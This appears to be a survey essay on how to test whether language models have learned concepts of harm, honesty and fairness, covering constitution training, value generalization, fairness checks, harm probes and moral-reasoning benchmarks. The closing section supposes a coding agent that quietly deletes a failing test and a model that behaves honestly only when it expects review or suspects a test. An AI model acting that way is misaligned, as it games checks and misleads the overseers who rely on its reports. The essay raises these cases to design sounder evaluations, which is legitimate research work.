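The original model gave unsafe answers more than 90% of the time. Every narrowly trained model was much safer across all categories, and even the worst gave unsafe answers at a rate about 56 percentage points lower. But the safety ranking of the constitutions changed with how much the test requests differed from the training data. After broad training, the virtue-based model was the safest, the consequentialist and deontological models tied, and the subordinate model came last. After training on harassment alone, the consequentialist model was clearly the safest. On misinformation, three of the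 broadly trained models did equally well, but among the narrowly trained ones, the consequentialist model did worse than the deontological and virtue-based models. A developer who chose a constitution by its results on familiar requests could therefore pick one that does worse on unfamiliar ones.

These safety tests can't show which ethical outlook a model has, because a model following any of the four constitutions should refuse to help with a bomb. A model that refused every request would also get a perfect score. Del Pinal and colleagues therefore added 360 statements, each typical or untypical of one of four outlooks, and asked the models whether they would say them. One statement, for example, is that people should follow moral rules even if this sometimes causes more harm, which a deontologist should accept and a consequentialist should reject.

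Each model received a score from 2 to 8. It could get up to four points for agreeing with its own outlook more than with the other three, and up to four for agreeing with that outlook more than the other models did.

| Constitution | Broad training | Narrow training |
|---|---|---|
| Virtue-based | 8 | 8 |
| Consequentialist | 8 | 7 |
| Deontological | 6 | 8 |
| Subordinate | 4 | 5 |

Ranks assigned at random would average 5, so the subordinate scores are no evidence that the subordinate outlook carried over. The scores of 8 for virtue are also weaker evidence than they look, because the original model already tended to agree with such statements. The best evidence is that consequentialist training made the model more utilitarian and less deontological, while deontological training did the reverse. If both kinds of training had only taught the model to be a good assistant, they should not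 have shifted its views in opposite directions.

Agreeing with a statement is still different from acting on it, as the charter models show. The revised answers may also have contained words such as "duty" or "consequences", and a model could learn to favour statements that use them. A stricter test would give the models practical dilemmas in which the four outlooks lead to different actions, worded without any outlook's vocabulary. Scoring it would require only the answer that each outlook implies, even though people disagree about the right answer to many such dilemmas. Repeating the study with larger models would also be useful, since one with 7 billion parameters may have only a rough grasp of the theories.

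### Which values move together

Training on one value often changes others. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, an OpenAI study, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) mixed a small amount of training on traits such as truthfulness, openness to correction and fairness into a model's ordinary reinforcement learning. On 44 of 53 other tests, including tests of deception and of cheating at tasks, the model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training. When the researchers restricted the trait training to conversations about health, the model still improved on tests unrelated to health.

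That result shows that the model learned more than how to behave well on medical questions. But so many test scores improved at once that it is hard to tell what it learned. A single tendency to be careful could raise scores for honesty, fairness and openness to correction together. Finding out whether these are separate values in the model requires a test in which they conflict.

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, did this on a large scale. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution and trained separate copies of four open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on one value at a time. They then tested the copies on 11,188 scenarios in which two of the values recommend different actions, or about 340 scenarios for each value on average. If a is the original model's score for a value and a′ is its score after training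 on another value, the effect is

- (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the score rose;
- (a′ − a) / a if it fell.

An effect of 0.5 means that training closed half the gap to a perfect score, and −1 means that the model never acts on the value any more. The main analysis covers the effects of training on the 49 values that had enough data.

Liu and colleagues tried to predict these effects before training. One method compared written descriptions of the values, on the assumption that values with similar descriptions would rise and fall together. Another compared directions in the model's activations, each calculated as the difference between the average activations for responses that support a value and those that oppose it. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.05 for the descriptions and 0.45 for the best methods based on activations. The highest correlation a similarity measure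 could reach was about 0.89, because it gives each pair of values a single score, while training on value A can affect value B more than training on B affects A.

The wording of two values barely predicts whether training on one will strengthen the other. The model's activations predict this better but leave most of the variation unexplained. The activations also helped to predict how firmly a model would hold several values at once. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 64 different sets of six values, then inserted a message in which the model appeared to have acted against them. Models whose six values had similar activations were more likely to return to those values (a correlation of 0.43). Similarity between the values' descriptions had no clear effect.

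Because every scenario forces a choice between two values, this study can separate far more rivals than the others. But the training examples for each value came from many domains, so the results show how one value affects another rather than whether a value learned from cheese extends to cars. A language model scored the responses, and its scores may reflect a different concept of a value than a person's.

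The predictions could still help testers decide which other values to check. If a model's activations for the intended value closely resemble those for another value, the model may have learned the other one, and a scenario where the two conflict would be a good test. Liu and colleagues left out 116 of the 2,145 possible pairs, those closest in wording, because it is hard to write a situation in which such similar values conflict.

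## What makes harm, honesty and fairness harder to test

If a network reads a 4 as a 9, everyone agrees that it made a mistake. The tester can list the other digits it might have reported, and a written rule determines how the digit is used afterwards. Reuse tests with digits, shapes and street scenes gave clear results largely because they met these conditions. The conditions are harder to meet for value-laden concepts, whose correct application depends partly on what is good, bad or permitted.

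### Cases without an agreed answer

AI companies often say they want their models to be helpful, honest and harmless. *Governing AI through character*, a study of Anthropic's public texts, points out that such values can conflict in a single case and mean different things to different groups.

In one test case from *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025), a man called Thomas resents splitting the household bills evenly with his fiancée, who earns quite a bit more than he does. Suppose he earns 3,000 a month, she earns 5,000 and the bills come to 2,000. At least three principles for dividing the bills could reasonably be called fair.

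| Principle | Thomas pays | His fiancée pays |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Shares in proportion to income | 750 | 1,250 |
| Equal amounts left over | 0 | 2,000 |

If the answer key gives 1,000, a model that answers 750 gets no credit, even if it correctly applied a different conception of fairness. But if a model recommends paying in proportion to income and then answers 800, it has made a mistake by its own standard. To separate disagreement from error, a tester can first ask the model for its principle, then give it a dozen couples with different incomes and check whether its amounts follow from that principle.

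Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral abilities of language models. Researchers compared the model's judgements with a reference answer in 52 of them, and assessed whether a judgement was reasonable in only 10. Snoswell and colleagues object that reasonable people can disagree about many moral questions, so there is often no single correct answer to compare with.

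But disagreement about hard cases leaves plenty of clear ones. No serious conception of fairness requires Thomas to pay 1,500 because he is left-handed. Let A(x) be the set of answers to case x that reasonable people accept. Instead of requiring a model f to give one correct answer, the tester can require that

- f(x) is in A(x) for every case x;
- f(x) = f(x′) whenever x and x′ differ only in something irrelevant.

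The second condition is a structural check. People only have to agree that the answers to the two cases should match, not on what either answer should be. Suppose a model tells couples to split the bills equally when the man earns more, and in proportion to income when the woman does. Each answer is in A(x), but the model fails the second condition because swapping the sexes changes its answer.

*HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui et al., 2025) used checks of this kind on eight language models. Its hiring test changed a candidate's gender or ethnicity but not their qualifications, and measured the gap in acceptance rates. Other tests, some of which compared real groups of cases, extended the study to nine areas of use, including medicine, law and education. A model's fairness in one area was a poor guide to its fairness in another. On medical questions with altered patient details, Claude Sonnet 4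 had the best score of the eight (0.81 out of 1) and LLaMA-3.2-3B the worst (0.18). On court cases, the small LLaMA model tied for the best score (0.78) and Claude had the second worst (0.28). This does not necessarily mean that the LLaMA model has a better concept of fairness in law, since a weak model may be equally inaccurate for every group.

A model that rejects every applicant would pass a check for equal treatment, so structural checks should be paired with cases where the right answer is clear. The tester must also decide which differences are irrelevant, which takes some of the judgement the checks were supposed to avoid. For example, a patient's sex should not affect how a broken wrist is treated, but it matters for abdominal pain because pregnancy is a possible cause.

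Combining the results into one score also takes judgement. Mekky and colleagues weighted severe harms three times as heavily as mild ones and moderate harms twice as heavily, and they acknowledge that this is partly subjective. With these weights, OpenAI's o4-mini scores 58.5 out of 100, just ahead of GPT-4.1-mini at 57.9. If moderate harms counted as much as severe ones, GPT-4.1-mini would lead by 58.2 to 57.6, based on their published results.

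### Requests that only sound harmful

Suppose a model has learned to detect requests that sound dangerous instead of requests that are dangerous. Most requests would get the same label under either concept, but the labels would differ for a question about how to kill a stalled computer program, and for a polite request for the new address of an ex-partner who moved away to escape the person asking.

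Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, examined this rival explanation across languages. They trained probes on a model's activations for harmful and harmless prompts in English, then applied them unchanged to machine translations into nine other languages. Earlier work had found that such probes transfer well even to languages with little training text, but its harmless prompts were easy to tell apart from the harmful ones. Balani and Panda's easy condition likewise paired harmful requests with ordinary instructions from an unrelated source. Their hard condition used XSTest, a published set in which the harmless prompts resemble harmful ones. (One passage in the paper describes both halves of XSTest as safe, apparently by mistake.) Prompt length alone separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.69 in the easy condition, but only 0.53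 in the hard one.

| Language | Qwen2.5-7B, easy | Qwen2.5-7B, hard | Aya-Expanse-8B, easy | Aya-Expanse-8B, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Spanish | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

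On the hard test, Qwen's concept of harm scores close to chance in Amharic. The easy test alone doesn't reveal this, because the Amharic score there is almost as high as the English one.

Balani and Panda trained a separate English probe for each condition, read it from a different layer, and changed both the harmful and the harmless prompts, so the comparison does not show that the easy probe had learned "sounds dangerous". Applying the easy probe unchanged to the hard prompts would show whether it had. They cite a study by Schwarz that comes closer. In that study, a simple probe scored at least 0.996 when the harmful and harmless prompts came from separate sources, but between 0.59 and 0.69 when each harmful prompt had a harmless partner with the same topic and similar wording.

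Poor translation could also explain part of the collapse. Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and measured how closely they matched the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese had nearly equal scores, but Qwen's AUROC fell by 0.208 from the easy prompts to the hard ones in Telugu, compared with 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. However, this check can miss changes in meaning, especially in prompts of this type. In English one can "kill" a program, but a literal translation into another language may refer only to ending a life. The translated prompt is then no longer clearly harmless, yet it still scores high because translating it back restores the English word. Native speakers would have to check whether each translated prompt still fits its label.

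AUROC can also overstate how well a detector works. According to Balani and Panda, another study found that ShieldGemma-9B, a model built to flag unsafe text, had an AUROC of 0.939, but caught only about 30% of harmful prompts when its threshold was set to flag 1% of harmless ones.

A tester can think of some of the rival concepts a model might have learned, such as "sounds dangerous" instead of harm, or "says only true things" instead of honesty. Under the second concept, a car dealer who truthfully reports that a car passed last year's inspection, but leaves out that it failed this year's, would count as honest. Other rivals come from how models work inside, and nobody would guess them from the meaning of the words "harm" or "honesty".

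### One axis for many verdicts

In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) found a possible rival of this sort. They asked Qwen2.5-14B whether it supported or opposed statements about contested issues, such as the legality of abortion, and looked for the direction along which its activations varied most. At layer 28 of 48, this direction accounted for 26.3% of the variation, and a statement's position along it correlated at 0.89 with the model's verdict.

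Pushing the activations along this direction also changed how the model labelled news headlines as positive or negative. It affected the choice between words such as "correct" and "incorrect", but not between "apple" and "banana". The direction even separated true from false statements about the order of letters in the alphabet. Lu and colleagues found similar effects in all eight models they tested, and concluded that the models use one general axis for what is good and what is true.

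For testers, this weakens the evidence that transfer provides. If a probe for harmfulness also works on questions about cruelty or theft, it may have learned harm, or it may be picking up a general signal of approval and rejection. The tester can separate these with statements in which truth and goodness vary independently:

| Statement | True? | Describes something good? |
|---|---|---|
| Smallpox has been eradicated | yes | yes |
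| Malaria has been eradicated | no | yes |
| The Black Death killed millions | yes | no |
| Smallpox killed millions last year | no | no |

A direction for harm should separate the first two statements from the last two, while a direction for assent should separate the first and third from the second and fourth.

The finding does not imply that models confuse goodness with truth. A teacher puts the same tick beside a correct date and a correct sum, but uses different knowledge to judge them. Nearly three quarters of the variation in Qwen's activations lay outside the axis, which leaves room for many separate concepts. The correlation of 0.995 with a separately derived truth axis is also less conclusive than it looks, because it is between the scores that the two axes give to the same statements. If those statements form two tight clusters, any two axes that separate the clusters will give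 highly correlated scores, even if the axes point in quite different directions.

In smaller models, the axis matched the model's own answers better than it matched the facts. Truth probes trained only on truthful answers have a similar ambiguity.

### Right answers and right reasons

Training on much of the internet exposes a model to many moral arguments and their conclusions. The model could give the right verdict on a familiar dilemma, with good reasons, by reproducing what people have written about similar ones. Julia Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in Nature in February 2026. They distinguish moral performance, which means giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which means giving them based on morally relevant considerations.

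UAB Reporter (2026), a university magazine, describes tests proposed in a paper. One is to write dilemmas that models cannot have seen and that invite a familiar but wrong response. In one example from the paper, artificial insemination makes a father his child's half-brother, as would happen if a man donated sperm to his own infertile son. A model that relied on resemblance to familiar cases might object that this is incest, although no relatives have had sex. Another is to ask the same question in different formats, because models have sometimes given opposite answers to the multiple-choice and open-ended versions of a question.

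A third proposal is to vary the details of a case systematically. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party, so a model's verdict should change when the party is added, but not when the lie is moved from Monday to Tuesday. Matched photographs served the same purpose in tests of pigeons. This method also requires less agreement among testers than an answer key does, because people who disagree about how Thomas should split the bills can still agree that incomes matter and the colour of the kitchen does not.

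Models react to irrelevant details. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) cites work by Shaw and colleagues in which incidental emotional context shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in cases with little ambiguity.

A model could pass all of these tests by predicting what most people would say instead of judging what is right. Its verdicts would change with details such as a surprise party but not with details such as the day being Tuesday, because people's verdicts follow the same pattern. Kilov and colleagues compare this to a system that predicts how people answer mathematical questions, including the common error that division always makes numbers smaller. In mathematics, a tester can expose such a system with questions that most people get wrong. A similar moral test would need cases in which most people would withdraw their first verdict on reflection,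 and testers would have to agree on which cases those are.

### Noticing what matters

Most test dilemmas signal what the model should pay attention to. They leave out background details, use words such as "steal" and "lie", and end with a direct question about what someone should do. Only one paper in the survey by Snoswell and colleagues gave models a raw stream of information from which they had to pick out what mattered.

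Kilov and colleagues tried to measure how much this help contributes. They gave 12 published stories to six models and to members of the public. Both groups had to pick out the morally relevant features, weigh them, give reasons, reach a conclusion and name any further information they needed. Other people then compared the answers in pairs, without being told which came from a model. A second experiment used 12 new stories with less morally loaded language, and professional philosophers answered them too.

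The comparisons were analysed with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each source of answers a strength β. If the human answers have strength 0, the chance that raters prefer the tested model's answer is 1 / (1 + e^(−β)). The table converts the published strengths for picking out relevant features into these chances, where 50% means raters are equally likely to prefer the model's answer or the human one.

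| Model | Published stories | New stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | no clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | no clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | no clear difference | no clear difference |

On the published stories, every model did at least as well as the public on all five tasks. On the new stories, three models did worse at picking out what mattered and two at weighing it, but none did clearly worse at giving reasons or reaching a conclusion. Kilov and colleagues conclude that standard tests overestimate moral ability because they remove the step of noticing what is relevant.

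That explanation is plausible, but the two experiments also used different stories and different people's answers as the standard the models had to beat. In both experiments, the researchers had picked the best of several human answers to each story. According to the 2026 version of the paper, GPT-4o, one of the models tested, had rewritten the new stories. A cleaner test would use the same stories with and without the loaded words and background details.

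The raters are another weak point. They did not prefer the philosophers' answers to the public's, which may mean that philosophers have no special skill with everyday dilemmas or that the raters could not recognise it. On average, about 73% of the raters of a given pair agreed with the majority, compared with the 62% or so that random choices would produce with roughly ten raters per pair. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

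Zhu and Lazar are more optimistic about newer models, though Lazar also worked on the earlier study. They re-examined MoReBench, a set of dilemmas for which philosophers had listed the points a good analysis should cover. When models analysed the dilemmas in their own words, they covered too few of these points to look like good moral reasoners. Zhu and Lazar instead asked the models to write the lists, as the philosophers had. On 100 dilemmas, GPT-5.4's lists covered 88% of the philosophers' points by weight, against 68% for its ordinary answers. For LLaMA 3.2 3B, a much smaller model, the figures were 81% and 54%.

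As with haiku and grid puzzles, the change of role matters, because a model that leaves a consideration out of an essay may still be able to list it. But the small gap between GPT-5.4 and a model with 3 billion parameters suggests that listing relevant points is too easy to reveal much about moral reasoning, since a long list of common concerns will include most of those points.

The answer key was also part of the problem. GPT-5.4 judged that 44% of the philosophers' points were tied too closely to one line of argument, which the benchmark's instructions forbid. After GPT-5.4 rewrote those points, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as a reviewer, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. The small Gemma 3 4B then scored 89.0, almost the same as Claude Opus 4.6 at 90.2. Neither set of scores establishes whether models reason well or badly, because the original scores depended on how the points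 were written and the new ones barely separate very different models. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that their results do not show whether the models' judgements rest on the right kind of reasons.

Asking a model for its reasons helps only if those reasons produced its verdict. Lu and colleagues showed that the verdict can come first. When they pushed Qwen towards a wrong answer along the judgement axis, it often wrote a coherent argument for that answer. For example, it defended the claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the dictionary by writing that "i" comes before "h" in the alphabet. Because they had interfered with the model, the experiment doesn't show how often its reasons come after its verdict in normal use.

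### Shared concepts and shared values

In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023), Sunayana Rane and colleagues argue that a machine has to share people's concepts before it can share their values. They analyse a machine that infers what people want from what they do. People act on their own picture of a situation, so the machine has to infer that picture too. If R is what a person values, C the concepts they use and a their observed actions, then

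P(R, C | a) ∝ P(a | R, C) P(R) P(C).

A machine that assumes everyone uses its own concepts can get people's values systematically wrong. Suppose a woman walks home the long way round a hedge that has a gap in it. Someone who knows about the gap and only wants to get home would take the long way 10% of the time, and someone who enjoys the longer path would take it 90% of the time. If the machine starts with even odds and assumes she knows about the gap, it concludes that there is a 10% chance she only wants to get home. If it allows an even chance that she sees the hedge as a barrier, that probability rises to 37%.

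A version of the argument also follows from the condition for a trainable output layer. Let v(g) be how good or bad people consider case g to be. A model with the concept map α can match their values only if some function ω satisfies

ω(α(g)) = v(g) for every g.

If the model's only concept of harm is physical injury, it may assign the same concept values to a friendly joke and a humiliating one, and then no choice of ω can give the two different values. The model has to keep every difference that matters to people, but its concepts need not be identical to theirs. It can draw extra distinctions or divide cases up in another way.

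The same equation shows why shared concepts are not enough. Even a perfect α does not determine which ω the model uses. The model could ignore harm, or use −v and seek it out. A con artist needs to understand honesty very well to know which statements will mislead people and which will make them suspicious. A capable model could likewise define harm, recognise it in every language and explain why each case counts, without aiming to avoid it.

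Some philosophers think that a person who is never moved by the judgement that something is wrong does not have the concept of wrongness. Others think such a person, called an amoralist, is possible. A tester can leave that dispute open, because what a model can recognise and what it will do are separate questions whichever side is right. Snoswell and colleagues similarly distinguish understanding moral reasons from acting on them, and believe that current models are much better at the first. Balani and Panda cite evidence of a split inside models too. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, so a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply.

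### Choices at a cost

We can tell whether a model aims to avoid harm from its choices, but not from its answers to questions about harm. The cheese experiment used choices instead of definitions, but the model gave up nothing by preferring a cheap print to an expensive painting. A stricter test would put the value being tested in conflict with something else the model has learned to pursue, such as finishing a task or pleasing a user.

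Suppose a model picks the action with the highest value of

r − wh,

where r is how far the action advances its other goals, h is its accurate estimate of the harm, and w is the weight it gives to harm. Models with w = 0 and w = 10 will answer every question about harm identically. Now offer a choice between doing nothing and an action with r = 5 and h = 1. The model will refrain only if w is more than 5. Raising r until it gives in would measure w, much as a series of gambles can reveal how much an agent values each state. This is also reuse, because a concept that the model has used for classifying now has to guide its actions.

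The conclusion depends on there being no other reason to refrain. If the model expects a penalty D with probability p for causing harm, it will refrain whenever

wh + pD > r.

With r = 5 and pD = 6, a model that gives no weight to harm will still behave perfectly. The tester therefore has to lower p, and the model has to believe that p is low. For example, a coding agent might be able to either report that its program fails a test or quietly delete the test. If it reports the failure when it knows a colleague will review the files, it may be honest or merely cautious. The tester learns more by giving it the same choice when the agent has good reason to think nobody will look. A capable model may still suspect that the situation is a test, and an honest report would then be weaker evidence that it values honesty.
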